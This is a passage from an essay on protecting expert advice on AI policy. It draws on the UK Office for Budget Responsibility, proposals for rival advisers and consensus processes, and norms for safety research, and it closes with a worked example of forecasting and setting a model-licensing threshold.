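But making researchers wait a year before they join AI companies is expensive. If a government institute has 100 researchers who stay for three years on average, about 33 leave each year. Paying their salaries while they wait would cost as much as employing 33 more researchers. If the government doesn't pay them, fewer people will take jobs at the institute. The researchers' knowledge will also be out of date when the year ends, because the leading models will have changed.

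### Separation of tasks

Governments can also have different people forecast, decide and evaluate. Before June 2010, the British chancellor set the budget and made the official forecast of its effects, with help from civil servants he could overrule. This was a conflict of interest, because a chancellor who wants to spend more has a reason to forecast strong growth. Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official growth and budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially three years ahead.

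The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, now makes the British forecasts, as the OBR explains in a briefing paper. The government still decides policy. The arrangement also deals with part of the reflexivity problem, because the published forecast already allows for what the government has decided to do. The OBR first prepares a forecast without new measures, then examines the cost of the government's proposals and includes them in the forecast it publishes.

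Forecasters may not receive all the relevant information that decision-makers have. Before the March 2024 budget, the Treasury knew of £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets that it did not share with the OBR, according to the OBR's *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits* (2024). The OBR forecast £430 billion of day-to-day spending by departments and assumed they would spend £2.9 billion less than their limits. In *OBR Review of the March 2024 Forecast for Departmental Expenditure Limits*, Hughes (2024) wrote as the OBR's chair that it would very likely have dropped this assumption if it had known about the pressures. He could not say how much higher the forecast would have been.

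The OBR had a legal right to any government information it reasonably needed, but it could not easily ask for figures it did not know existed. Discussions of departmental spending had also been less formal than those about tax or welfare, because departments had usually stayed close to their limits. James Bowler, the Treasury's most senior official, defended his staff in Civil Service World's *'The Treasury acted within the law'*, while Hughes told MPs that there had been a "systemic failure" and perhaps a misunderstanding on both sides. In July 2024, HM Treasury (2024) promised new rules requiring it to give the OBR an assessment of these pressures, which the OBR will need more staff time to examine.

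The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* bars Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) from considering the effects of alternative policies. This probably helps to keep it out of party politics, but voters get no official forecast of the options the government rejected. The OBR notes on its website that its Dutch equivalent does assess opposition parties' plans. An AI safety adviser under the British rule could not compare a licensing scheme with a ban.

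The OBR must also assess the accuracy of its own forecasts at least once a year. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the following financial year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) found that the actual figure was £152 billion. Tax receipts were almost exactly as forecast, and nearly all of the £65 billion gap came from spending. Part of the extra spending was due to persistent inflation and high interest rates, and part to a new government's decision to spend more. Only the first part counts against the forecasters, because the law required them to assume existing policy. The OBR is judging its own work, but it publishes the data so that others can check.

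### Rival advisers, dissent and consensus

A single advisory body can steer a government without saying anything false. Kurtulmus imagines a city that can improve health by building either parks or bicycle lanes. The health benefits are similar, but parks do more for the economy and bicycle lanes do more for the environment. Advisers who prefer bicycle lanes can report the environmental benefits and leave out the economic ones. Restricting advisers to the questions they are asked would prevent this, but it would let the government get the answer it wants by choosing the questions.

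One remedy is to have two advisory bodies, which can expose each other's mistakes and omissions. Ministers also find it harder to say that they merely followed the science, since they must choose whose advice to follow. But when the two bodies disagree, the public has to judge which the government should have believed. Kurtulmus therefore prefers a single body whose members can publish reasoned dissents, as judges on the US Supreme Court do. The majority's advice still has priority, and readers can see from the dissents what evidence it left out.

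Rival forecasts may also weaken reflexivity. If depositors read two forecasts, one that 10 per cent of customers will withdraw their money and another that 70 per cent will, they have less reason to act alike than if they read only one. But newspapers may print only the 70 per cent forecast.

Nobody has tested these arrangements in AI policy, and researchers disagree about whether more voices would help. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that governments have good summaries of the evidence, such as the International AI Safety Report, but that there is no process for researchers to work out what they agree on. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024. Bommasani proposes trying a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates there, with surveys of researchers' views before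 and after the conference. Suitable subjects would include which safety tests are reliable and how to set the threshold at which a law applies.

Bommasani takes the IPCC as a model. Its authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, express uncertainty in standard terms and can record alternative views. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that authors working this way agree most easily on central estimates and may play down extreme possibilities. This would be a serious drawback in AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks. Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment a consensus, whereas Kurtulmus values a second body partly because it can reveal groupthink.

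NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks it could manage this conflict of interest much as it manages those of its reviewers. The comparison is not very convincing, because a conference can't recuse itself from its sponsors the way a reviewer can from a paper.

Sarma and colleagues prioritise structured disagreement over consensus. They want decision-makers to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. They would make forecasters independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They would also have outsiders challenge the assumptions of influential AI forecasts, test how much the results depend on those assumptions, and compare the predictions with what happens. Universities, government, civil society and international partnerships would share this work.

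AI forecasters who are independent of the companies also have less access to information. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant sign that progress may suddenly accelerate, but AI companies are best placed to measure it. Outsiders who had to infer it from indirect signs would be much less reliable. Independent forecasters would therefore need something like the OBR's right to information, along with a duty on companies to volunteer important information.

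### Norms for AI safety research

Another way to protect advice is to raise the standard of the research behind it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one independent team to try to prove it wrong.

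A small pilot suggests that independent checks would be a big change. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie was the only person who judged them.

Outside replication can catch honest mistakes and the effects of a conflict of interest. It gives less protection against reflexivity, because a safety test's results can replicate every time and the test can still stop working once developers train their models to pass it. Replication is also expensive, and retraining just the four main models in Tice and colleagues' experiment would cost about $140,000. A laboratory that adopts the code first pays these costs while its rivals publish sooner, which is why Navaie treats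 adoption as a problem that laboratories must solve together.

Full openness could also help attackers or reveal company secrets. Navaie's code therefore lets researchers withhold material if they list what is missing, give the reason, explain who can get access and how, and say when they will reconsider.

### Staying outside or going in

Safeguards on official advice achieve little if officials don't want the advice. Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, had become the AI Action Summit when Paris hosted it in 2025. She suggests three responses. Researchers can try to persuade officials or the public that AI safety matters. They can develop policies that also serve a government's other aims, such as using AI to speed up vaccine development, which would help against pandemics that people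 cause using AI. Or they can prepare detailed proposals for when an accident or a surprising new AI ability revives interest.

Whittlestone insists that the other benefits must be genuine. An adviser who promotes a safety measure to ministers as a growth policy, without saying how little growth it would bring, does what the bicycle-lane advisers did. Proposals drafted before an accident are easier to examine calmly, though they may not fit the accident that happens.

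Researchers outside government can do all of this without official approval, but they often lack the facts. The OBR missed £9.5 billion despite its legal right to information, and a university researcher has no such right to an AI company's information. Advisers on the inside may see the facts but be unable to repeat them, and they may also have reasons to keep quiet within the committee. Kurtulmus cites a parliamentary report which found that during the pandemic some British scientists began to fear that ministers were shifting responsibility for hard decisions onto them. Advisers who expect to be blamed may avoid recommending a policy with easily visible harms, even if it is better overall.

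Kurtulmus suggests that committees could keep their members' names secret if opposition parties helped to choose the members. This might encourage frank advice, but it would stop outsiders from checking whether members own shares in AI companies. Because so many AI experts have such ties, the loss of scrutiny seems to outweigh the benefit for committees on AI.

The fteval Journal's *Governing with Evidence* (2026), a collection of studies of advisory systems in several countries, concludes that neither maximum autonomy nor close alignment with politics guarantees that advice has an effect. It probably makes sense for a field to have people both inside and outside government. Those who go in should negotiate what they may publish before they start, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

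### A worked protocol

Suppose a health ministry worries that criminals will use AI to shut down hospital computers. It asks an AI safety researcher how many such attacks to expect next year, and how powerful an AI model should be before its developer needs a licence. The numbers that follow are invented.

Before starting, the researcher declares £30,000 of shares in an AI company, free access to that company's models, and a newspaper article calling for licences. The researcher sells the shares. The university still needs the access, so another team tests that company's models. Because of the article, the ministry hires a second researcher, who opposes licensing, to make a separate forecast. The ministry publishes the declarations and what it did about each one.

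Both researchers record their forecasts before the minister decides, without seeing each other's. They agree to count an attack if it closes a hospital's main computer system for at least a day and investigators find that the criminals relied on a general-purpose AI model. The first researcher expects 12 attacks without licensing (80 per cent range 5 to 25) and 8 with it (80 per cent range 3 to 18). The second expects 6 either way. The first also predicts that two developers will keep their models just small enough to avoid the licensing rule.

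For the threshold, an outside evaluator tests 40 existing models and finds that 10 could carry out the main steps of an attack. The researcher then works out what three possible rules would do, assuming the test results are all correct.

| Who needs a licence | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained with over 10^26 operations | 5 of 10 | 3 | 0 |
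| Models trained with over 10^25 operations | 9 of 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Models over 10^25 that also show dangerous abilities in a test | 9 of 10 | 0 | 22 |

The researcher doesn't recommend a rule. Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 covers four more dangerous models and ten more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than two and a half times as much harm as licensing a harmless one, and the minister has to judge whether it does. Adding the test spares 13 harmless models but requires 22 tests, so it is worthwhile if a test costs less than about 60 per cent as much as an unnecessary licence. Bommasani mentions combined rules of this kind because computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk.

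The minister chooses the combined rule. On the same day, the ministry publishes both forecasts, the table and the researchers' reasons for disagreeing. It withholds the test questions, which developers could train on, and the methods of attack, which criminals could copy. As Navaie's code requires, it lists what it has withheld and why, explains how others can apply for access, and sets a date to reconsider. If the minister had made no decision within 60 days, the researchers could have published the rest themselves.

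Other people now take over testing new models (the evaluator), issuing licences (a licensing office) and counting attacks (the hospital regulator). The national audit office will compare the count with the forecasts. An official signs a statement that the ministry has given both researchers every figure likely to change their forecasts and will pass on any it learns later. The first researcher agrees not to work for a licensed company for a year, in return for payment from the ministry. The process takes three months and costs more than twice as much as asking one person. In an emergency, the ministry could skip the second forecast and the tests but still require a declaration and a dated forecast, which would take only an afternoon.

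A year later, the regulator has counted nine attacks. Assuming the forecast averages were exact and the attacks were independent, the chance of exactly nine would be about 12 per cent if the first researcher was right about everything, 9 per cent if that researcher was right to expect 12 attacks without licensing but licensing had no effect, and 7 per cent if the second researcher was right. The count therefore hardly helps to decide between these possibilities.

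The audit office also learns from the other records that six of the nine attacks used models that no licence covered, and that three developers, not two, had kept their models just below 10^25 operations. The minister now has a reason to change the rule, though nobody knows whether the rule prevented any attacks.

The first researcher adds the nine attacks to the data for next year's forecast, with a note that licensing was in force.
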